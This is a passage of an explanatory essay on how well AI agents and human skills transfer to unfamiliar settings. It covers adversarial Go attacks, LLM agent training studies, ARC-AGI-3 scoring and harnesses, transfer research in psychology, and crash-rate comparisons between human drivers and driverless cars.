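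Amateurs can beat the attacking program at Go. It beat KataGo by steering the game into an unusual kind of position in which KataGo wrongly evaluated a large group of its own stones as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by some of the same researchers, tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these defences worked against the original attack, but none worked against a new attacker trained to beat the improved program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, so the extra training had dealt with many examples of the weakness without removing it.

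KataGo's results against ordinary opponents accurately measured its play against them but did not show its worst case, because hardly anyone plays like the attacker. Professionals may have blind spots too, but nobody can look for them by playing millions of games against a frozen copy of a professional. People can, however, change their play after losing in the same way a few times. Few drivers try to make a driverless car fail, so the Go result is a better analogy for sabotage than for ordinary traffic.

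### Agents trained across many worlds

The best evidence that agents can learn more than narrow tricks comes from much more varied training. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA (2023), trained in a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program varied the landscape, the objects, the goals and the rules about what happens when two objects touch. The number of possible tasks was vast. AdA often could not see the rules and had to discover them by experiment over several attempts at the same task.

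DeepMind tested AdA on hand-designed tasks kept out of its training. AdA improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people who tried the same tasks. It used only its memory of earlier attempts, with no change to its network. Larger networks, longer memory and a richer set of training tasks all helped. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce agents that adapt to some changes. However, the test tasks used the same simulated physics and the same kinds of object and rule as the training tasks. The result shows that AdA could adapt quickly within a very large family of tasks, but not that it could play Breakout.

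SIMA 2 (2025), also from DeepMind, plays games made by different companies. It combines the Gemini language model with training on commercial video games, sees the same screen as a human player, and follows instructions given in words. DeepMind reported that it roughly doubled the first SIMA's success rate and came much closer to human players on the games it trained on. It also did better than the first SIMA on games it had not trained on, though it succeeded much less often on these than on familiar games. One of the new games was a version of Minecraft. People have written a lot about Minecraft online, so Gemini had probably learned a good deal about the game before SIMA 2 first played it.

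SIMA 2 and AdA arrived at their flexibility by different routes, and the field seems to be dividing along similar lines. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, analysed more than 2,000 publications on the environments that researchers use for reinforcement learning. They describe a split between agents that rely on a language model's prior knowledge and agents that learn to generalise within one domain. They also repeat the complaint that agents with superhuman scores can fail badly after minor changes. The Atari results support this for agents trained on one version of one game, but it would be a mistake to apply it to AdA without testing. (Newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3 give language models games without instructions.)

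### What games leave out

If an agent's score drops after one segment changes colour, there are few possible causes, and anyone with the software can repeat the experiment. Researchers can also train a new agent on the altered game to find out how hard it is, as Witty and colleagues did, whereas a hospital cannot easily run a similar test with its patients.

Atari games are convenient for experiments because they leave out many difficulties of real settings. A game reports the score exactly and at once, and an agent that dies can start again. Agents in these experiments died many thousands of times while learning, which is acceptable in a game. A halved score in Ms. Pac-Man also cannot be converted into a real-world measure such as crashes per million miles. Blüml and colleagues concede that results from such stylised pictures may not apply to realistic settings, and that it is hard to say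 how much a given drop in performance matters without a common scale of difficulty.

Driving also has no single score that covers safety, progress, comfort and the law, so engineers have to choose what to reward. A poor choice can produce odd behaviour even when the setting stays the same. In the Atari experiments by Toromanoff and colleagues, training capped every reward at one point, so the agent playing Bowling learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time.

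## Language models and agents in unfamiliar environments

In CoinRun, researchers generated the levels themselves, so they knew exactly which ones an agent had practised on. Testers rarely know exactly what a language model was trained on, because the training text is enormous and developers seldom publish a list of it. An environment that testers consider new may therefore have appeared in the model's training data.

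Testing a model on a recent game only partly rules out prior knowledge. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training text ends). But the game is a sequel, and players had written about the original for years. The win could reflect skill at learning new games, knowledge of the original, or both.

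A model can also be trained for a test without seeing its answers. Chollet's original ARC-AGI puzzles are grids of coloured squares, which language models receive as grids of digits. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly described 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving such puzzles, although the prompt had not given the colours or named the test. This is good evidence that the model's training data contained ARC material.

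The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that developers went further, perhaps unintentionally. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles and try to solve them, a program can check its solutions, and the developers can train the model on the correct ones. The hidden test puzzles would still be new, but a high score on them would be weak evidence that the model could handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

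Researchers can partly separate what a model learns in training from what it already knew. They test it in several environments, train it in one of them, and test it again in the others. The model's earlier knowledge affects both scores, so the difference between them shows the effect of the training.

### Training in one environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B, in five text environments. In WebShop, the model looks for a product that fits a description. In SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it makes Minecraft items from ingredients, in ALFWorld it does household tasks, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. During training, the model tried each task eight times, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat the actions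 from its better attempts.

The larger model's scores, out of 100, were:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
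| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Across both models, scores rose in 28 of 40 cases in environments where the models had not trained, but the average gain was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. In the environment where each had trained, the gains were about 51 and 41 points. Skill carried over much better within an environment. When the larger model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

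Whether scores rose depended heavily on the destination environment. All eight scores rose in TextCraft and all eight in BabyAI, but only three of eight rose in SearchQA and three of eight in ALFWorld. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, so an agent that phrases a command wrongly gets no hint about how to correct it.

Training the larger model in SearchQA produced the biggest gain, raising its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. Before training, it tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box. Afterwards it searched for the key details, which is useful in both environments.

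Training in BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list and then failed to produce valid actions in WebShop, which doesn't provide one. If so, the model may have been able to do the shopping tasks but lost points for badly formed commands. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so the list of actions can't be the whole explanation.

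Further training in the new environment usually solved the problem. After training in WebShop and then in TextCraft, the larger model scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly better than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. A developer who can train an agent where it will work therefore doesn't need much transfer, but most developers can't train in every website and office their customers use.

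### When training elsewhere does harm

Two months earlier, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta and several universities had found mostly negative transfer. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), they trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (laboratory tasks) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). Success rates in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 cases. Training in ALFWorld lowered Llama's WebShop success rate from 34.4 to 15.2 per cent in one set of runs, but raised the WebShop scores of both Qwen models.

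The two studies used different models and scored WebShop differently, and their models also had different starting points. The original Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there had almost no room to fall. Liu and colleagues therefore gave one version some practice in WebShop beforehand, and trained another on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Eleven of the 16 falls were in environments where the model had just been prepared in this way. These falls show a model forgetting what it had recently learned, which is different from failing to use a skill in a new environment.

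Some training environments did less damage than others. Liu and colleagues compared two properties of the environments. State information richness is how much an agent has to read at each step, which they measured in characters. Planning complexity is how hard it is to make a long plan, which they measured by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps, the maximum.

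| Training environment | Characters per step | Steps per attempt | Rank for success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two best training environments gave the agent a lot to read and required long plans. Realism didn't improve transfer. ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar tasks, yet training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld success rate from 18.0 to 10.0 per cent, while training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered it only to 13.0 per cent. Many other properties would fit a ranking of only four environments equally well, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

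The researchers therefore added irrelevant text to what the agent read in about half of the training attempts, such as a remark that the wall was blue or a description of a monitor showing a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Of 15 success rates in other environments, 11 were higher than after ordinary training, three were lower and one was unchanged. With the more thoroughly prepared model, the ALFWorld success rate was 25.8 per cent after training in WebShop with the extra text, compared with 17.0 per cent after ordinary WebShop training.

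This experiment is better evidence than the ranking because the task didn't change. It shows that practice at ignoring clutter helps, though a naturally rich environment may help for other reasons. The benefit was mostly a smaller drop in performance, since only one of the 15 rates was above the model's rate before training.

Written reasoning made a larger difference. When Liu and colleagues trained the prepared model in ALFWorld and let it reason in words before each action, it succeeded in 30.5 per cent of WebShop tasks. Without the reasoning, it still learned ALFWorld well but succeeded in 1.0 per cent of WebShop tasks. A buyer who tested it only in ALFWorld would have had little warning of its poor performance in WebShop.

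### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers often train models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested over 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most had failed to transfer their gains to other fields. Whether the gains transferred seemed to depend more on the training method than on the model's size or design.

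To check this, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The table gives average scores over four tests of each kind, and the middle row is for the copy that imitated the larger model's long reasoning.

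| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four individual scores average 51.0.) Both methods nearly doubled the mathematics score, so a buyer looking only at mathematics would have found the two copies almost equal. But imitation more than halved the score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, while reinforcement learning raised it.

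Huan and colleagues also found that imitation changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, including on subjects unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it is less likely to alter the rest of the model's behavior.

The gains in other reasoning are less impressive than they appear from the averages. About two-thirds of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The untrained copy had not learned to follow instructions, so it may have failed partly because its answers were in the wrong format. The programming results are clearer evidence, since reinforcement learning on mathematics raised that score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it to 21.9.

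These tests needed only a single reply. Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but their agents lost skill in other environments, so the method doesn't guarantee transfer when a model has to act over many steps.

### Task lengths in different fields

Another way to look for general ability is to compare a model's performance across fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR had measured it mainly on software and research tasks, where it was doubling about every seven months, and wanted to know whether other fields were similar.

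In a preliminary version of the comparison, horizons were roughly similar for software, science questions, mathematics contests and Tesla's self-driving software, but about 100 times shorter for ordinary computer use. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* describes a test of such computer tasks, which took people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded about 73 per cent of the time, and the best systems then available succeeded a little over 40 per cent of the time. Yet those systems could find information in texts that a person would need days to read. Because the tasks that take people longest may be easy for a model, the time a person needs is a poor common scale of difficulty.

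A later edition of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other fields but very different absolute lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. It also warns that the human times are closer to those of a new hire or a remote contractor than to those of someone who already knows the job. An eight-hour horizon thus doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's day of work. (GDPval's tasks, which come fully explained, have a similar limit.)

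### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well people and models learn an environment they have never seen. It consists of 135 small games. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and acts by pressing a few keys, clicking, or both. Nobody explains the goal or the rules, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels in a game combine ideas from earlier ones.

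The designers banned letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and things fall. They also wanted every game to be different, and considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of separate programs for each. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones, and their rules overlap little. In Procgen, by contrast, the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels.

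The screen changes only when the player acts, so there is no penalty for deciding slowly. This makes the games convenient for language models, but unlike driving in traffic, where conditions change while the driver decides.

For the human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants, who received a payment for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at each game. About ten people usually tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

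The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least one person in a small group could solve each game. On the public games, which are the easier ones, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and less than 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation picked its measures to get a striking result. The accusation of bad faith seems too strong, since the foundation published the completion figures. But the comparison is uneven, because the AI figure is one model's average.

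The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level it is

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the median number among people who completed that level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. There is a small bonus for beating the median.

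Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A model that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, and then gets stuck, scores

(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 0.10, or 10 per cent

although it finished more than half of the levels. A very low score therefore doesn't mean that a model understood almost nothing.

The foundation first used the second-best player on each level as its baseline, then switched to the median because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. On the revised scale, the best model at the March 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private set of 55 hidden games. Even an average tester would score below 100 per cent, and OpenAI estimates from the records of play that testers averaged about 48 per cent on the public games.

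### What the harness adds

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model each new picture and the record of earlier moves, and sends back the model's action. In early experiments on a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without help and 97.1 per cent with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0 per cent both ways. The builders had seen only three of the games when they wrote their harnesses, so the help worked on some unseen games and not on others. The high score was partly due to the strategy that people had worked out and built into the harness.

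Some harnesses contain no strategy and only affect what information the model retains. In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary (compaction), the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

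GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger difference on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
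|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best comparable score had risen from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in about six months. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these are different tests, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. It adds that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

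The adapter supplied memory. It contained no rules or strategies for the games, and the same model chose every action, so the adapter did not supply the missing intelligence. Human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, which makes the adapter fairer for comparing models with people. For comparisons between companies, the standard harness is fairer because each model gets the same help. It also tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do.

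The 62.7 per cent therefore measures Astra under a handicap that people did not have, and the 99.9 per cent measures Astra together with its maker's memory system. Customers who use the model through OpenAI's products get something closer to the setup with the memory system. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That is better than human-level performance on these games, by a measure the foundation chose before anyone knew the result.

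Astra was much more expensive than a person. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score accounts for experience of the game but not the cost of thinking.

The games were hidden, so Astra could hardly have memorised them. But OpenAI had known the format for months, and outsiders can't tell how much similar material was in the training data. The foundation's warning about practice puzzles applies here too. Its analysts saw Astra write down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and use them to plan, which is some evidence of real learning during play. They also say the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and they don't claim Astra is generally intelligent.

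Researchers still disagree about why weaker systems fail. The foundation took the success of the Duke harness as proof that leading models could perceive the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. It also distinguishes scores in the official competition from scores on the public games. In the competition, systems must play hidden games offline, on one graphics processor, within nine hours. On the public games, leading models run through their makers' own services with no such limits and no standard verification, so a score of one kind is weak evidence of how a system would do on the other.

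## How far human skill transfers

People trust each other with new tasks because they did earlier ones well, and they tend to trust machines in the same way. For more than a century, psychologists have tested how far a person's skill transfers to new tasks, and it often transfers less than we assume.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practise marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, and tested them before and afterwards on other words. In another experiment, people estimated the areas of paper shapes and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, all but one improved more on shapes like those they practised with than on different ones. The exception had noticed their own tendency to guess too low, and correcting for that helps with any shape.

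Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks have elements in common. They suspected that even judging areas of 41 and 42 square centimetres might be partly separate skills, because one person's typical error was 6.2 at the first size and 3.1 at the second. They put the odds against chance at only 7 to 1 for that person, but chance was a very poor explanation for four of the six sets of results they examined. Their theory doesn't require anyone to define an element in advance, so it is easy to find a shared one whenever skill transfers.

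### Near and far transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related tasks, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) gives driving a different model of car as an example of near transfer. Getting better at mathematics by studying Latin would be far transfer.

"Far" can mean several things, though. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), the psychologists Barnett and Ceci set out nine dimensions of transfer. Three concern content: the kind of skill learned, the change in performance being measured, and how much the person has to remember without help. The other six concern context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting, and the form of the task, such as written or practical. An American who rents a car in New Zealand stays within the same field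 of knowledge but changes place, and may not have driven for months. Barnett and Ceci therefore thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

Sala and Gobet went ahead and estimated one for several kinds of training. They combined experiments on children in meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Chess lessons raised scores on tests of thinking and schoolwork by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Music lessons gave 0.16 and working-memory training 0.12. (Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it.)

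These gains depended on whether the control group was passive or active. Children in a passive control group do nothing special, while those in an active one get a different new activity, which controls for the effects of excitement and expecting to improve.

| Training and what it was meant to improve | Gain over passive controls | Gain over active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music, on other abilities | 0.25 | 0.03 |
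| Working memory, on other abilities | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Near transfer remained under the fairer comparison, but far transfer almost disappeared. Only one chess study had an active control group, and it found a gain of 0.10. The average gain of 0.34 is therefore weak evidence that chess skills transfer, although *Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores, cites it as a sign that they do. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of cognitive ability, but this could be because people who are good at such tests are more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

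Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report a larger analysis that combined 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, including adults and players of video games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 before corrections. It was 0.00 when they used only active control groups and allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They also answer the objection that a single average lumps together different kinds of training. They found no sign that the results varied by more than chance, as they should have if some kinds worked and others didn't.

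### Researchers who do find far transfer

The dispute over music is partly about what the active control groups were learning. *Near and far transfer* (Bigand and Tillmann, 2021) reanalysed the data from *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020). In some of the studies, the control children had practised the skill being tested, such as picking out the sounds in words, so the effect of music training was being compared with near transfer from the control activity. When Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons, they found a significant effect of 0.234.

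The objection is fair, though they chose what to remove after the results were known. *Cognitive enrichment through art* describes another meta-analysis, by Román-Caballero and colleagues, which covered only children learning an instrument and found an effect of 0.26. Literacy and short-term memory improved, but general intelligence and mathematics did not. Learning music may well have a small effect on other skills.

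The best single piece of evidence for far transfer is a trial in primary schools in Mainz, Germany. In *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 31 first-grade classes (572 children) to either ordinary lessons or half an hour of working-memory exercises a day for 25 school days. The teachers presented the exercises as a normal part of school, so the children did not know they were in an experiment.

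Working memory improved immediately. Scores for geometry, abstract reasoning and impulse control showed no significant gain at first, but gains appeared over the next 6 to 13 months and reached 0.24 to 0.38 standard deviations. Three years later, the trained children were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic type of secondary school. If effects take this long to develop, many earlier trials measured them too soon. The trials would then differ on Barnett and Ceci's dimension of time. But this is one trial against many null results, and the researchers knew the type of secondary school for only 393 of the children, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

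These trials tested whether practice at one thing makes people better at thinking in general, and mostly it doesn't. They didn't test whether people can use a skill they already have in a new place. People who cope well in an unfamiliar setting may be drawing on years of ordinary experience, which a five-week course could not provide or remove.

### A video game without familiar cues

Researchers can make a person's experience useless for a task, even though they cannot remove it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, takes a key and reaches a door. They then redrew the game in different ways, keeping the layout and the shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them to finish as fast as possible,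 but did not explain the goal.

| Change to the game | Average time, minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks everywhere, to hide the plain ones | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
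| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to nearly 3 minutes. Almost everyone went to the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did in the version with plain blocks. Knowing that a ladder is for climbing helped, but knowing to approach anything that stands out from its background helped more. With all the cues hidden, people wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, since the most frustrated players are likely to have quit.

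Dubey and colleagues compared people with a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for the programs of the time. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the ordinary version and 6,500 for a version redrawn without familiar pictures. The program needed about 4 million for each. It started with no knowledge of ladders, so disguising them made no difference.

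However, people were still about 600 times more efficient than the program in the redrawn version. Familiar pictures therefore explain only a small part of their advantage in that game. The players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually means left, and that games have goals. The program did have one assumption built in, that things that look alike behave alike, and when the researchers made that assumption useless it took nearly twice as long. (It also started from nothing, unlike a current language model.)

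Experience can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 players saw a princess and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much. People are flexible partly because their knowledge suits the situations where they usually use it, so changing a game can make people as well as programs do worse.

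### The first snow of the season

Driving on snow uses the same car, controls and rules as driving on a dry road, so it should be a case of near transfer. Eisenberg and Warner (2005), in *Effects of Snowfalls on Motor Vehicle Collisions, Injuries, and Fatalities*, matched 1.4 million fatal crashes in 48 American states between 1975 and 2000 with daily weather records. They also matched records for 17 states in the 1990s, covering 13.5 million crashes that caused injuries but no deaths and 22.9 million that only damaged property. Snowy days had 45 per cent more damage-only crashes and 23 per cent more injury crashes than dry days, but 7 per cent fewer fatal crashes.

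The first snowy day of the year had about 14 per cent more fatalities than other snowy days. Older people had a much higher death rate in first snowfalls, according to The Vindicator's *It's the first snow of winter that sneaks up on drivers*. It seems that even drivers with decades of winter experience may still need some practice each year.

Extra traffic may also explain some of the additional deaths on the first snowy day. The study counted crashes per day, not per mile, and Eisenberg told HealthDay, in *First Snowfall Most Perilous for Drivers*, that people certainly drive less when it snows but may take a couple of snowfalls to start cutting back. He thought snowy days in general had fewer deaths mainly because people drive more slowly.

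Correcting for traffic could reverse the result for fatal crashes. If people drive over about 7 per cent fewer miles on snowy days than on dry days, the fatal crash rate per mile is higher in snow. If they drive 20 per cent fewer miles, the fatal crash rate per mile is 0.93/0.80 = 1.16 times the dry-day rate, and the injury crash rate is 1.23/0.80 = 1.54 times the dry-day rate.

*Risk of death in crashes on Ontario's highways* cites a study of American interstates, by Khattak and colleagues, that corrected for distance driven. That study found 5.86 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres in snowstorms and 0.41 in clear weather, a ratio of about 14. Snowstorms on fast roads are an extreme case. *Effects of winter precipitation on automobile collisions, injuries, and fatalities* (Black and Mote, 2015) found only 19 per cent more crashes in 13 American cities during snow, sleet or freezing rain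 than in matched dry periods. *Winter Precipitation Hazards in the United States*, also covering 13 cities, found a larger increase in risk when it assumed that people drove less. The size of the effect is uncertain, but people plainly don't drive equally well in all weather.

### Visitors on unfamiliar roads

A foreign driver may have to deal with new signs, new customs and traffic on the other side of the road. New Zealand, where people drive on the left, has many such visitors. According to *Overseas licence crash statistics*, published by the country's transport agency, NZTA, drivers with overseas licences were involved in 21 of an average 310 fatal crashes a year between 2015 and 2019, and in 5.7 per cent of all fatal and injury crashes. NZTA cannot calculate a crash rate per kilometre because nobody knows how far visitors drive.

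Most of the available comparisons don't show that visitors drive less safely than residents. RNZ's *Foreign drivers pose no extra threat on NZ roads* (2019) reports transport ministry data suggesting that visitors crash less often than residents, although there was no exact count of foreign drivers. In The New Daily's *Foreign drivers ‘no more dangerous’ than Australians* (2018), the road-safety researcher Mark King says that foreign drivers pose no greater risk in Australia. The motoring club RACV disagreed in The Border Mail's *International drivers a bigger crash risk*, saying that visitors make more insurance claims than their numbers would predict and are at particular risk when they first arrive. A claim rate per visitor doesn't correct for distance driven either, so the dispute remains open.

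There is better evidence that visitors crash for different reasons. Watson, Wilks and colleagues found that in Queensland from 1993 to 1998, crashes involving visitors were less likely to be linked to alcohol or speeding and seemed to come from unfamiliarity with Australian conditions. According to ministry figures in the Bay of Plenty Times, about a third of overseas licence-holders at fault in New Zealand crashes had failed to adjust to local rules or conditions, as had about half of those at fault in fatal crashes. Wintec's *New research on overseas drivers challenges perceptions* (2017) adds that many Asian drivers struggled with roundabouts, which are rare at home, and that visitors had difficulty with mountain roads, fog and snow.

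Drivers can be less skilled on unfamiliar roads even when their overall crash rate is ordinary. Suppose that over the same distance, residents have 60 crashes from drinking and speeding and 40 from other causes. Visitors have 20 from drinking and speeding, the same 40 from other causes, and another 30 because they don't know the roads. Visitors then have 90 crashes to the residents' 100, even though unfamiliarity causes a third of the visitors' crashes. Tourists' sobriety and caution may therefore hide the effect of unfamiliar roads on their overall crash rate.

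### One human rate for many conditions

A human crash rate is an average over weather, roads and drivers. With the interstate figures, if 1 per cent of driving takes place in snowstorms, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.41 + 0.01 × 5.86 = 0.46 crashes per million kilometres

and if 3 per cent does, it is

0.97 × 0.41 + 0.03 × 5.86 = 0.57

The second group of drivers has nearly a quarter more crashes per kilometre than the first, though both drive equally well in any given weather. A driverless car that matched people exactly in clear weather and stayed parked in snowstorms would have 12 per cent fewer crashes per kilometre than the first group and 29 per cent fewer than the second, even though it was no better at driving.

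A crash rate per mile can misjudge people who drive very little or a great deal, because crashes may not rise in proportion to distance driven. Regev (2018) notes this concern in a study of crash risk by driver age, sex and time of day. A fair comparison therefore needs human drivers who drive similar amounts on similar roads in similar weather, or at least an estimate of how much any differences matter.

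## Crash records of driverless cars and human drivers

A crash benchmark is human drivers' crash rate per mile, which researchers compare with an automated vehicle's rate. They usually take the crashes from police records and the miles from government traffic estimates. The way they count can affect the result as much as driving quality.

American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo argues that 3.3 is the right comparison for a driverless fleet, because a company counts each of its own cars that crashes. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would seem to crash nearly twice as often if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

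Researchers also need to compare driverless cars with human drivers from the same places, years and types of road. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reports Waymo's finding that drivers on surface streets (roads other than freeways) are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often in Memphis as in Boston. A driverless fleet with the same fatal crash rate as Boston's drivers would therefore look much safer than human drivers if it were compared with those in Memphis.

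Differences in reporting rules are harder to adjust for. Since 2021, the federal government has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 the rule covered almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures someone or causes enough damage, and many don't report it even then. Police never hear about more than half of American crashes, including about a third of those with injuries.

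Researchers can add an estimate of these missing human crashes, though a national estimate may not suit a particular city. They can limit the count to crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that set off an airbag, but this leaves far fewer to compare. Or they can read the companies' reports and discard incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported, which takes judgement.

### The average driver and the attentive driver

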